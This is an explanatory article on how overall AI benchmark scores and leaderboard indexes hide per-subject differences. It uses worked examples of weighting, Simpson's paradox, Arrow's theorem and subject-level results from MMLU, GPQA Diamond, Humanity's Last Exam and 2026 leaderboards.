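# How overall benchmark scores hide differences between subjects, and how subject results change AI model rankings

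## How results on many subjects become one score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in and produce text, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A single benchmark often covers many subjects, such as law, organic chemistry and algebra. Evaluators usually combine each model's results on all the subjects into one overall score, then publish the scores and rank the models by them on a leaderboard. The ranking within a subject may be different. For example, the top model overall may get fewer chemistry questions right than the model below it, and readers can't tell this from the overall scores alone.

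An item is one benchmark question or task, and evaluators usually mark a model's answer to it as right or wrong. A subject is a labelled group of items, such as college physics.

### From a question to a leaderboard

For example, one high school mathematics item in Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test from 2020, is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the choices. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) give a model each item as a block of text. The block contains a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the item with its options lettered A to D, and finally the word "Answer". The model computes a probability for each of the four letters as the next piece of text, and the evaluators take the most probable letter as its answer. The correct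 letter here is B, so the item scores 1 if B is the most probable and 0 otherwise.

A model's subject accuracy is the number of items it answers correctly in a subject divided by the number of items in that subject. GPT-3, the largest model in the 2020 study, reached 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where random guessing gives 25%. The model's subject profile is the full list of these accuracies, 57 for MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues also calculated accuracy over all the items together, which was 43.9% for GPT-3. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question sets, ranked above it with 48.9%.

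Grading takes more work when the answer is not a letter. About three quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark, call for a short written answer, and the same correct answer can be written in different ways, such as a decimal or a fraction. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, therefore used a second language model to grade the responses. They told it to extract the final answer, compare it with the correct one, allow a small margin on numerical problems, and return yes or no without trying to solve the problem itself. Models also do not always give the same answer twice. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the UK government's public code for running a science benchmark, runs each question four times by default.

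### Three benchmarks and their subjects

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, many of them practice papers for real examinations. The test uses 14,079 of these questions, and the rest serve as solved examples or for adjusting settings. Every subject had at least 100 test questions, but some had far more. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaned version that leaves out a catch-all "miscellaneous" subject. It has 13,232 questions in 56 subjects, with a median of 173 per subject. College physics is the smallest, with 91 questions. Professional law has 1,534 and moral scenarios 895, so these two subjects supply 18% of the questions.

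MMLU is now too easy for the leading models, which answer more than 90% of it correctly, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper. Statisticians still use the old results because they cover so many models. Xie and colleagues, for example, had item-by-item answers from 4,272 models.

GPQA Diamond is much smaller and covers biology, physics and chemistry. Its questions come from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions written by experts in those fields. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34% of the original set right, even though they spent an average of more than half an hour online on each question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts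 got wrong. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology. One more correct biology answer therefore raises a model's biology accuracy by over five percentage points, but its overall score by about half a point.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models of the time had failed it, which is partly why scores began so low (GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, got 2.7%). Contributors chose the subject labels for their own questions, using more than a hundred, including chess and classical ballet. The organisers group these into eight broad categories for reporting: mathematics has 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry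 7%, engineering 4%, and a category for everything else 9%. About 14% of the questions include an image, and evaluators drop these for models that handle only text. *ReThinker* (2026) gives the text-only part as 2,158 questions, 976 of them mathematics, so dropping the image questions raises the share of mathematics from 41% to 45%.

Evaluators in 2026 have largely moved on to newer tests. The company Artificial Analysis tests models independently of their developers, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current version of the company's main index. The list includes the coding tests FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a set called HLE-Diamond, but not MMLU or GPQA Diamond.

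### Two ways to average

Suppose a benchmark has $K$ subjects. Subject $s$ has $n_s$ items, and the model's accuracy on it is $a_s$. The question-weighted average (also called the micro-average) is the share of all items that the model answered correctly:

$$A_{\text{question}}=\frac{n_1a_1+n_2a_2+\dots+n_Ka_K}{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_K}$$

The subject-weighted average (or macro-average) is the plain mean of the subject accuracies:

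$$A_{\text{subject}}=\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_K}{K}$$

The question-weighted average counts each subject in proportion to its number of questions, while the subject-weighted average counts all subjects equally. The table shows how much the largest and smallest subjects in each of the three benchmarks count under each average.

| Subject | Items | Share of question-weighted average | Share of subject-weighted average |
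|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professional law | 1,534 of 13,232 | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| MMLU, college physics | 91 of 13,232 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 93 of 198 | 47.0% | 33.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 19 of 198 | 9.6% | 33.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | about 1,025 of 2,500 | 41% | 12.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, engineering | about 100 of 2,500 | 4% | 12.5% |

The two averages agree when all subjects are the same size, or when a model does equally well on large and small subjects. Otherwise they can differ considerably. On the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues report a question-weighted score of 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. The plain mean of its eight category accuracies is only 10.0%, because the model did best in mathematics (18.6%), the largest category. DeepSeek-R1, which was strongest in other subjects,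 scores 8.5% on both averages. The choice of average therefore changes the gap between these two models, and it can also change the order in which models rank.

The same two models show a rank reversal, in which one model beats another overall but loses to it in a subject, or the order flips between two subjects. DeepSeek-R1 trailed o3-mini by almost five points overall but led by 10.4% to 5.2% in the humanities and by 14.5% to 6.5% in engineering. The engineering lead may amount to only five questions, since the published percentages fit nine correct answers against four in a category of 62 text-only questions.

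### Indexes that merge many benchmarks

An average over subjects uses results from one benchmark, where all the items were selected and graded the same way. A multi-benchmark index combines whole benchmarks, which may differ in format, difficulty and even the unit of the score. Scoring 50% on one test can be harder than scoring 90% on another, so whoever builds an index has to decide how to combine the results.

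Artificial Analysis uses fixed weights to combine nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. It sorts them into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the total. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the model Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Its total is 26.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) regularly revises the index's contents, so a total means little without the version number.

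The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a statistical route. Its maker, the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks without setting their weights by hand. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

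Each model has a capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark has a difficulty, $D_b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark climb as capability rises. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The published index uses different units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.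 Epoch AI says these numbers, which are not percentages, are meaningful only for comparing models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would still give useful results.

### Why evaluators want one number

One reason to combine tests into an index is that a single test is useful for only a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, after which they no longer separate the best models. An index can drop or move beyond such a test and still track progress over a longer period. For instance, Epoch AI used its index to report that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since.

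An overall score also makes it possible to rank any two models. With 57 separate accuracies, one model clearly ranks above another only if it wins in every subject. Often the models have not all taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table, and the fitted scale let them compare models that had few benchmarks in common.

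A model's score also depends partly on chance. It would have been a little different if the test-makers had picked other questions of the same kind, or if the model had answered the same questions on another day. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. A confidence interval is a range around the score, usually set at 95%, which means it extends about two standard errors to either side. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam gives GPT-5 a score of 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points, which matches a 95% interval for 2,500 questions.

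An overall score is less noisy than the subject scores behind it because it is based on more questions. On the full exam of 2,500 questions, GPT-5 scored 25.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%, a gap larger than either model's margin of error. With only 100 questions, about the size of the engineering category, GPT-5's margin would be plus or minus 8.5 points, and the 3.7-point gap would be well within both models' margins. Even the full exam cannot separate some models, such as OpenAI's o1 at 8.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 7.8%, each plus or minus 1.1 points. For this reason, Scale AI, the data company that built the exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, groups models on its leaderboard by statistical significance rather than raw score.

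## Why the overall leader can trail in individual subjects

Even if every published accuracy were exact and unaffected by chance, the model with the best overall score could still trail a rival in most subjects. An average combines gains and losses, so a large enough lead in one subject can make up for deficits in all the others. The lead required depends on how much each subject counts toward the average.

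### The condition for an overall lead

Take two models, A and B, that answer the same items. Their accuracies in subject $s$ are $a_s$ and $b_s$, and the subject's weight $w_s$ is the share of the overall score that it supplies. Weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. The weight is the subject's share of the items in a question-weighted average, and $1/K$ in a subject-weighted average of $K$ subjects. A's overall lead over B is then

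$$w_1(a_1-b_1)+w_2(a_2-b_2)+\dots+w_K(a_K-b_K)$$

Model A leads model B overall when the sum of the subject gaps (A's score minus B's), each multiplied by the subject's weight, is positive. A subject can therefore decide the order because it has many questions or because the models differ widely in it.

A cannot lose every subject and still lead, because a sum of negative terms is negative. But A can lose every subject except one. Suppose A wins only subject 1 and trails by an average of $g$ points over the rest of the benchmark. A still leads overall if

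$$a_1-b_1>\frac{1-w_1}{w_1}\,g$$

In Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics has 41% of the questions, so a model that leads only in mathematics can still lead overall if its lead there is more than 1.4 times its average deficit elsewhere. In the cleaned version of MMLU, professional law has 11.6% of the questions, so a lead in law would have to be more than 7.6 times the deficit. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a lead in one subject would have to be more than 56 times the deficit. A model is therefore much more likely to lead overall because of one subject when the benchmark has a few large categories.

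If model A scores higher than model B in every subject, A leads overall however the subjects are weighted. If each model scores higher in at least one subject, which one leads overall depends on the weights.

### A worked example

A benchmark has 600 law items, 300 biology items and 100 physics items. Model A is better at law, and Model B is better at biology and much better at physics.

| Subject | Items | Model A | Model B | A's lead | Contribution, question-weighted | Contribution, subject-weighted |
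|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 600 | 90% | 84% | +6 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 300 | 80% | 82% | −2 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Physics | 100 | 60% | 78% | −18 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | +1.2 | −4.7 |

A gets 540 + 240 + 60 = 840 items right and B gets 504 + 246 + 78 = 828. A leads on the question-weighted average, 84.0% to 82.8%. B leads by a wider margin on the subject-weighted average of the same answers, 81.3% to 76.7%.

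The order under question weighting depends on how much of the benchmark is law. Keep three biology items for every physics item, and B's average lead outside law is (3 × 2 + 18) / 4 = 6 points. That equals A's lead in law. If law makes up a share $p$ of the items, A's overall lead is

$$6p-6(1-p)=12p-6$$

A leads overall only when $p$ is above one half. With 400 law items instead of 600, both models would get 660 of 800 items right. With 300 law items, B would lead by 576 to 570.

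The threshold depends on the balance between biology and physics. A leads when the biology share plus three times the physics share is below 75%. B would therefore lead on a benchmark of only law and physics once physics exceeded 25% of the items, but if the benchmark had only law and biology, biology would have to exceed 75% for B to lead.

### How much law and physics count in real benchmarks

In the cleaned MMLU data that Xie and colleagues use, professional law has about 17 times as many questions as college physics. In a question-weighted average, a one-point lead in law cancels a deficit of about 17 points in college physics. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports 102 college physics questions in the original test set, where the ratio is 15. The counts probably depend partly on how much free practice material the students who compiled MMLU could find in each subject.

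Other benchmarks with similar coverage give law and physics quite different weights. *The WoW* (2026) groups related subjects and counts the questions in MMLU and two Chinese exams, CMMLU and C-Eval. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) gives the counts for a harder successor to MMLU.

| Benchmark | Law items | Physics items | Law items per physics item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,763 | 640 | 2.8 |
| CMMLU | 1,129 | 422 | 2.7 |
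| C-Eval | 47 | 57 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,101 | 1,299 | 0.8 |

MMLU-Pro filtered the original MMLU questions, removing 35% of those in law and 27% of those in physics. It then added 888 physics questions from other sources but no law questions. A model that is strong in law and weak in physics could therefore lead on MMLU but not on MMLU-Pro, even if its accuracy in both subjects stayed the same.

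Leaving a subject out of an overall score gives it a weight of zero. HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford University, once had two leaderboards that reported an MMLU score. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) explains that HELM MMLU used all 57 subjects, while HELM Lite used only abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Skill in law therefore had no effect on the MMLU score in HELM Lite, and the same model often had different scores on the two leaderboards.

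The choice of average also matters more when models have similar scores. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) reports both averages for six small models on the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions. On the question-weighted average, Google's Gemma 3 4B scores 58.23% and Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B scores 58.25%, a difference of about three questions. On the subject-weighted average, Qwen3 1.7B leads by 60.27% to 59.54%, so its advantage lies mainly in the smaller subjects. All six models still rank in the same order on both averages. The other adjacent models are at least 2.9 points apart, and reweighting changes those gaps too little to reverse them.

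### Simpson's paradox

A model can outscore another in every subject and still score lower overall if evaluators test the two on different mixes of questions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. A difference that holds within every group can reverse in the combined data when the groups make up different shares of each side's total.

The overall leader can trail in individual subjects when evaluators drop the items that a model did not answer. Suppose a test has 100 law items and 100 harder physics items. Model C answers all of them. Model D answers all the law items but only 20 of the physics items, so its score is based on 100 law items and 20 physics items.

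| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 90 of 100 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Physics | 50 of 100 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All scored items | 140 of 200 (70.0%) | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |

C is more accurate than D in both subjects but scores 7.5 points lower overall. Law, the easier subject, makes up half of C's scored items and 83% of D's. If D had the same accuracy in each subject but an even mix of items, it would score 62.5%, so the easier mix raises its overall score by 15 points.

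Evaluators can avoid the reversal by using the same subject weights for both models, which gives D 62.5% and the other model 70.0%. However, D's physics accuracy still comes from only 20 items, which may have been the easiest ones for it. Evaluators can also mark missing answers as wrong, which lowers D to 46.5% but doesn't distinguish declining to answer from making a mistake. Or they can compare the models only on the 120 items that both answered, but only 20 of those are physics items, so physics has little effect on the result.

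Humanity's Last Exam has a milder mismatch. Mathematics makes up a larger share of its text-only questions than of the full exam, so a text-only model that is good at mathematics gains a little. The law, biology and physics example has no such mismatch, because A and B answered the same 1,000 items and A won one subject.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

When subjects have equal weights, those with wider score gaps between models have more influence on the ranking. In the worked example's subject-weighted average, all three subjects have the same weight, but physics contributes nine times as much as biology to B's lead because the gap between the models is nine times as wide in physics. The problem is worse when tasks use different units. To avoid it, some evaluators rank the models on each task and then combine the ranks.

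One way to rank models overall is by mean rank, a model's average position over all tasks. Model A comes first in law and second in the other two subjects, so its mean rank is 1.67. Model B's is 1.33, so B leads. Another way is by win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. A wins one of its three comparisons with B, so B leads here too.

Ranks put all tasks on the same scale, but they discard the size of each gap. B's mean rank would be the same if it led by one question each in biology and physics and trailed by 40 points in law. A one-question lead can easily be chance, so an order based on ranks may depend on differences that would disappear if the test were repeated.

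*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) summarizes one set of models by both mean rank and mean accuracy, and the two measures group the models differently. By mean rank, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B lead, followed by a group of similar models that includes Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 8B. By mean accuracy, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b join the two leaders at 80% or above, while the rest of that group scores below 80%.

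### Arrow's theorem and the effect of adding a model

Combining ranks from many tasks resembles combining ballots in an election, and it has some of the same problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. They then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In their version, no rule that uses only the models' ranks on each task can meet all four of these conditions:

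- No single task decides the overall order whatever the other tasks show.
- If one model ranks above another on every task, it also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models are in the comparison.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of rankings, given at least three tasks and three models.

The win rate meets the first two conditions but fails the third, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth model to an example with three models and nine tasks.

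| Tasks | Order of Models 1 to 3 | Order with Model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each, and Model 3 has 7. Model 4 is then added, and it comes first on no task. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and Model 1 beats it on six, so Model 2's total rises to 19 and Model 1's to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for Model 1, but their rankings give 16.) Model 2 now leads alone, although Models 1, 2 and 3 are in the same order as before on every task.

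Adding weak models can also reverse the order of two stronger ones. In the earlier example, Model B has two wins and Model A has one. Two more models then join the ranking, scoring 86% and 85% in law, and both scoring 50% in biology and 40% in physics. Both are far worse overall than A or B, but their law scores fall between A's and B's. A beats both in all three subjects and gains six wins, while B beats them only in biology and physics and gains four. A now leads by seven wins to six. A developer could exploit this by submitting weak models chosen to score between its own model and a rival in one subject.

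Counting tasks separately for each pair of models solves this particular problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines a rule called pairwise majority, which ranks one model at least as high as another if the first does at least as well on half or more of the tasks. Other models don't affect the result for that pair.

But pairwise majority may not produce a ranking at all. In the nine-task example, Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five, so the results form a circle with no winner. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) acknowledges this weakness but argues that the majority results do form a consistent order in many realistic benchmarking situations. For instance, a circle cannot occur if the models finish in the same order on more than half the tasks. The paper's claim does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that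 must handle every possible pattern of rankings.

Evaluators have not agreed on whether to base overall results on ranks. Stanford CRFM's earlier HELM leaderboards used win rates, but its *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (2025) reports a mean score.

### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that rank-based rules can go wrong, but it gives no measure of how often or how badly, and it does not cover averages of scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks. One is diversity, or how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For $n$ tasks and $m$ models they define it as

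$$W=1-\frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

Each model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all tasks, and $\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. $W$ is 0 when every task gives the same order, because the totals are then as far apart as possible. When the rankings differ strongly between tasks, high and low ranks cancel, which brings the totals close together and $W$ close to 1. The original three models in the nine-task example have totals of 17, 17 and 20, which gives a diversity of 0.96.

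The other property is sensitivity, or how much the final ranking can change when the order of models within each task stays the same. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels, which bring every model closer to the same chance score. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels stays intact, the gaps between models shrink to $\alpha$ times their former size, which has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by $\alpha$. In the worked example, randomising just over a third of the law labels would put B ahead. Zhang and Hardt used a computer to search for the amounts of noise that would disturb the ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the set of lower-ranked models whose addition would most disturb the order of those top models.

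Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores, including MMLU, and eleven that use win rates. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among those that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with sensitivity, measured as the share of model pairs that changed order. Among those that use win rates, the correlation was 0.61. The language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could reverse the order of 12% of its model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on more varied tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54%. Zhang and Hardt think part of this difference comes from the models, since almost anyone could submit one to the leaderboard.

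These figures describe the worst case. The search could randomise 99% or more of the labels in a task, which almost removes the task from the benchmark. Few evaluators would choose such extreme weights. Zhang and Hardt defend the setting with a check on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. They divided its 1,000 categories at random into 20 tasks, and the same search hardly changed the ranking of 112 models. Heavy noise therefore has little effect on the ranking when the tasks all measure much the same thing.

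The trade-off between varied tasks and stable rankings also arises partly from how weights affect a lead. If one model outscores another on every task, no weighting can reverse their order, but if each does better on some tasks, some weightings can. A benchmark made of near-copies of one task would have a very stable ranking, but it would not show how models differ across subjects. Rankings on a varied benchmark are less stable partly because models have different strengths.

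### Splitting a subject or a benchmark in two

A subject-weighted average gives every subject equal weight, so it depends on how the items are divided into subjects. In the worked example, B leads on this average by 81.3% to 76.7%. Suppose the 600 law items are split into contract, criminal, constitutional and property law, with 150 items each, and each model's accuracy is the same in all four as it was in law overall. Law then supplies four of the six subjects, and A leads by 83.3% to 82.7%, even though neither model's answers have changed. The question-weighted average stays at 84.0% for A and 82.8% for B because it weights every item equally, regardless of subject.

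MMLU's subject labels give some fields more weight than others when the overall score averages all 57 subjects equally. Mathematics counts at least four times, because abstract algebra and elementary, high school and college mathematics are separate subjects. Professional law counts once, although it has 1,534 questions and all of MMLU's mathematics has 1,064.

The same problem affects indexes that combine whole benchmarks. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the choice of benchmarks acts as a set of weights, because the fit makes the total squared error over all recorded scores as small as possible:

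$$\sum_{m,b}\big(\text{recorded score}(m,b)-\text{predicted score}(m,b)\big)^2$$

Each model's average score on a benchmark supplies one term in the fit. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give every model that took it two nearly identical terms. The benchmark would then have about twice the weight in the fit, although the questions and answers would be the same. By the same logic, a field with five similar benchmarks has more influence on the index than a field with one. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

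They suggest fitting the index to results on individual questions instead. Splitting a benchmark would then not affect the index, but the number of questions in it would. Xie and colleagues warn that one scale fitted to all the questions may mostly reflect the subjects with the most questions. An evaluator who wants to avoid the splitting problem therefore has to accept the influence of large subjects or set the weights deliberately.

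### Choosing weights for a use

No set of weights is neutral. Weighting every question equally favours subjects with many test questions, weighting every subject equally favours fields split into many subjects, and rank-based rules count a tiny lead as much as a large one. People choosing a model can set weights that match their intended work. A patent law firm, for example, might expect 80% of its questions to be about law, 15% about biology and 5% about physics. With those weights, Model A scores 87.0% and Model B 83.4%. For a tutoring service whose questions are split equally between biology and physics, A scores 70% and B 80%. If the test questions resemble the real ones, the law firm has good reason to choose A and the tutoring service B.

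That condition is often hard to meet. Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work, and careful weights cannot make up for missing tasks. They still suggest that people who apply their method give more weight to the benchmarks they find most reliable or relevant. However, a developer who has already seen the results can look for weights that put its own model first. Publishing the weights and the reasons for them before the test makes this harder.

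A single ranking may not serve users who want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes choosing the top models so that no large group of users would prefer an excluded model to all the chosen ones. In simulations with data from LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of AI answers, the standard way of turning votes into one ranking sometimes did not meet this condition.

Evaluators who publish a single ranking can state the range of subject weights over which it holds. To see whether the ranking of Models A and B holds for a different mix of work, a reader would only need to check whether the biology share plus three times the physics share is below 75%.

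## How much model rankings change from subject to subject

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best models often trail in a particular subject or kind of task. But many of these gaps are only a point or two, and some come from a handful of questions.

### The leading models in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported on 18 November that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had entered the index in third place with 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis also has a Coding Agent Index, which tests models on complete programming tasks, and six indices for fields of work. Neon leads its *Legal Index*, while Fable 5.2 leads its *Economics Index*.

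| Index | Gemini 4 Neon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 61 | 65 |
| Coding Agent Index | 59 | 58 |
| Legal Index | 64 | 63 |
| Economics Index | 63 or lower | 67 |

Fable 5.2 leads Neon by four points overall but trails it by one point in coding. That one-point gap doesn't show that Neon is better at coding, because each model ran in its own developer's coding program and Fable 5.2 used a lower effort setting than it did for its overall score. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below Neon overall, also scored 58 in coding.

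The change of leader between law and economics may have little to do with either subject. Questions about law make up only 45% of the Legal Index: 30% for correct answers, and 15% for not giving a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. The rest comes from general tests of office work, reasoning, long documents and software use. Questions about business make up 30% of the Economics Index, which gives no credit for avoiding wrong answers. The rest comes from general tests that also count towards the Legal Index.

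Google's recent models are unusually good at avoiding wrong answers. When Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon's predecessor, did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one 11% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). If Neon and Fable 5.2 differ as much on law questions, that gap alone would give Neon an advantage of almost six points on the Legal Index, so Neon could lead in law without knowing more law than Fable 5.2.

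Carbon itself is a clearer example of an overall leader that trails elsewhere. On 28 October it took first place on the Intelligence Index with 59 points. It had the best score on four of the nine evaluations, which together carry 45% of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5, one point behind overall, led Carbon by 62 to 59 on the Coding Agent Index. (Three weeks later the same two models had 58 and 55, so the coding index itself had probably changed.)

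Carbon also trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that gives each model an Elo rating. Kimi K3.1 Pro was rated 1678 and Carbon 1609, a gap that on the usual Elo scale means Kimi K3.1 Pro would win about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 13 points below Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Even two settings of the same model can rank differently on one test than they do overall. Neon scores 61 overall at its highest effort setting, about a point more than at the next setting down. But on GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning over long documents, it scores 28.0% at the highest setting and 33.4% at the lower one.

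A one-point overall lead, such as Carbon's over Opus 5.5, could be due to chance. Two of the science tests in the Intelligence Index are small, with 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 questions in CritPt v2. If a model attempts each task once and solves about half, its 95% confidence intervals are about ±12 points on the first test and ±15 on the second. The tests make up 15% and 10% of the overall score, so their uncertainty alone could move it by about 2.3 points in either direction.

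One model can also lead in every field. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that Claude Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis's field indices when they were introduced earlier in 2026. But Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, in five of the six indices, so doing well on that one test raises a model's score in five fields.

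Results vary more on a test with separate questions for each field. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong guesses. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that no model led in all six of the test's domains. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

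Artificial Analysis now presents these domain results as a colour chart. Within each domain, green marks the highest score and red the lowest. The colours show roughly how the models rank, but a domain where all models score within two points of each other looks the same as one where scores span 40 points.

A common scale makes the size of such differences easier to see. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate capability scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general Epoch Capabilities Index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in one domain. A model that does better in mathematics than its general score predicts therefore gets a mathematics score above its general score, in the same units. The cybersecurity version adds benchmarks that the general index does not use.

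### Three GPT-5 models on the same questions

Accuracies on a single benchmark are easier to interpret than indices that mix several tests. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three OpenAI models on 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark that covers 285 graduate disciplines. Xu and Wu asked each model every question 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, which removes most of the chance variation in the models' answers. The table gives the results for seven of the 13 subjects.

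| Subject | Questions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 180 | 62.8% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Engineering | 135 | 66.5% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Medicine | 57 | 71.3% | 68.1% | 74.4% |
| Literature and arts | 41 | 55.9% | 59.9% | 64.0% |
| Economics | 17 | 74.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| History | 16 | 65.1% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Law | 6 | 37.3% | 61.3% | 55.3% |
| All 13 subjects | 500 | 63.4% | 65.7% | 67.1% |

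GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 1.4 points overall, which is about seven questions. Half of that lead comes from medicine, which has only 11% of the questions. In science and engineering, which together have 63%, Sol does no better than GPT-5.5.

Sol trails GPT-5.5 by 0.5 points in science, 1.4 in history and 6.0 in law, but these differences could all be chance. Even with 50 answers per question, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 0.8 points in science, 2.5 in history and 4 in law. None of the differences is more than 1.5 times the standard error given here for its subject.

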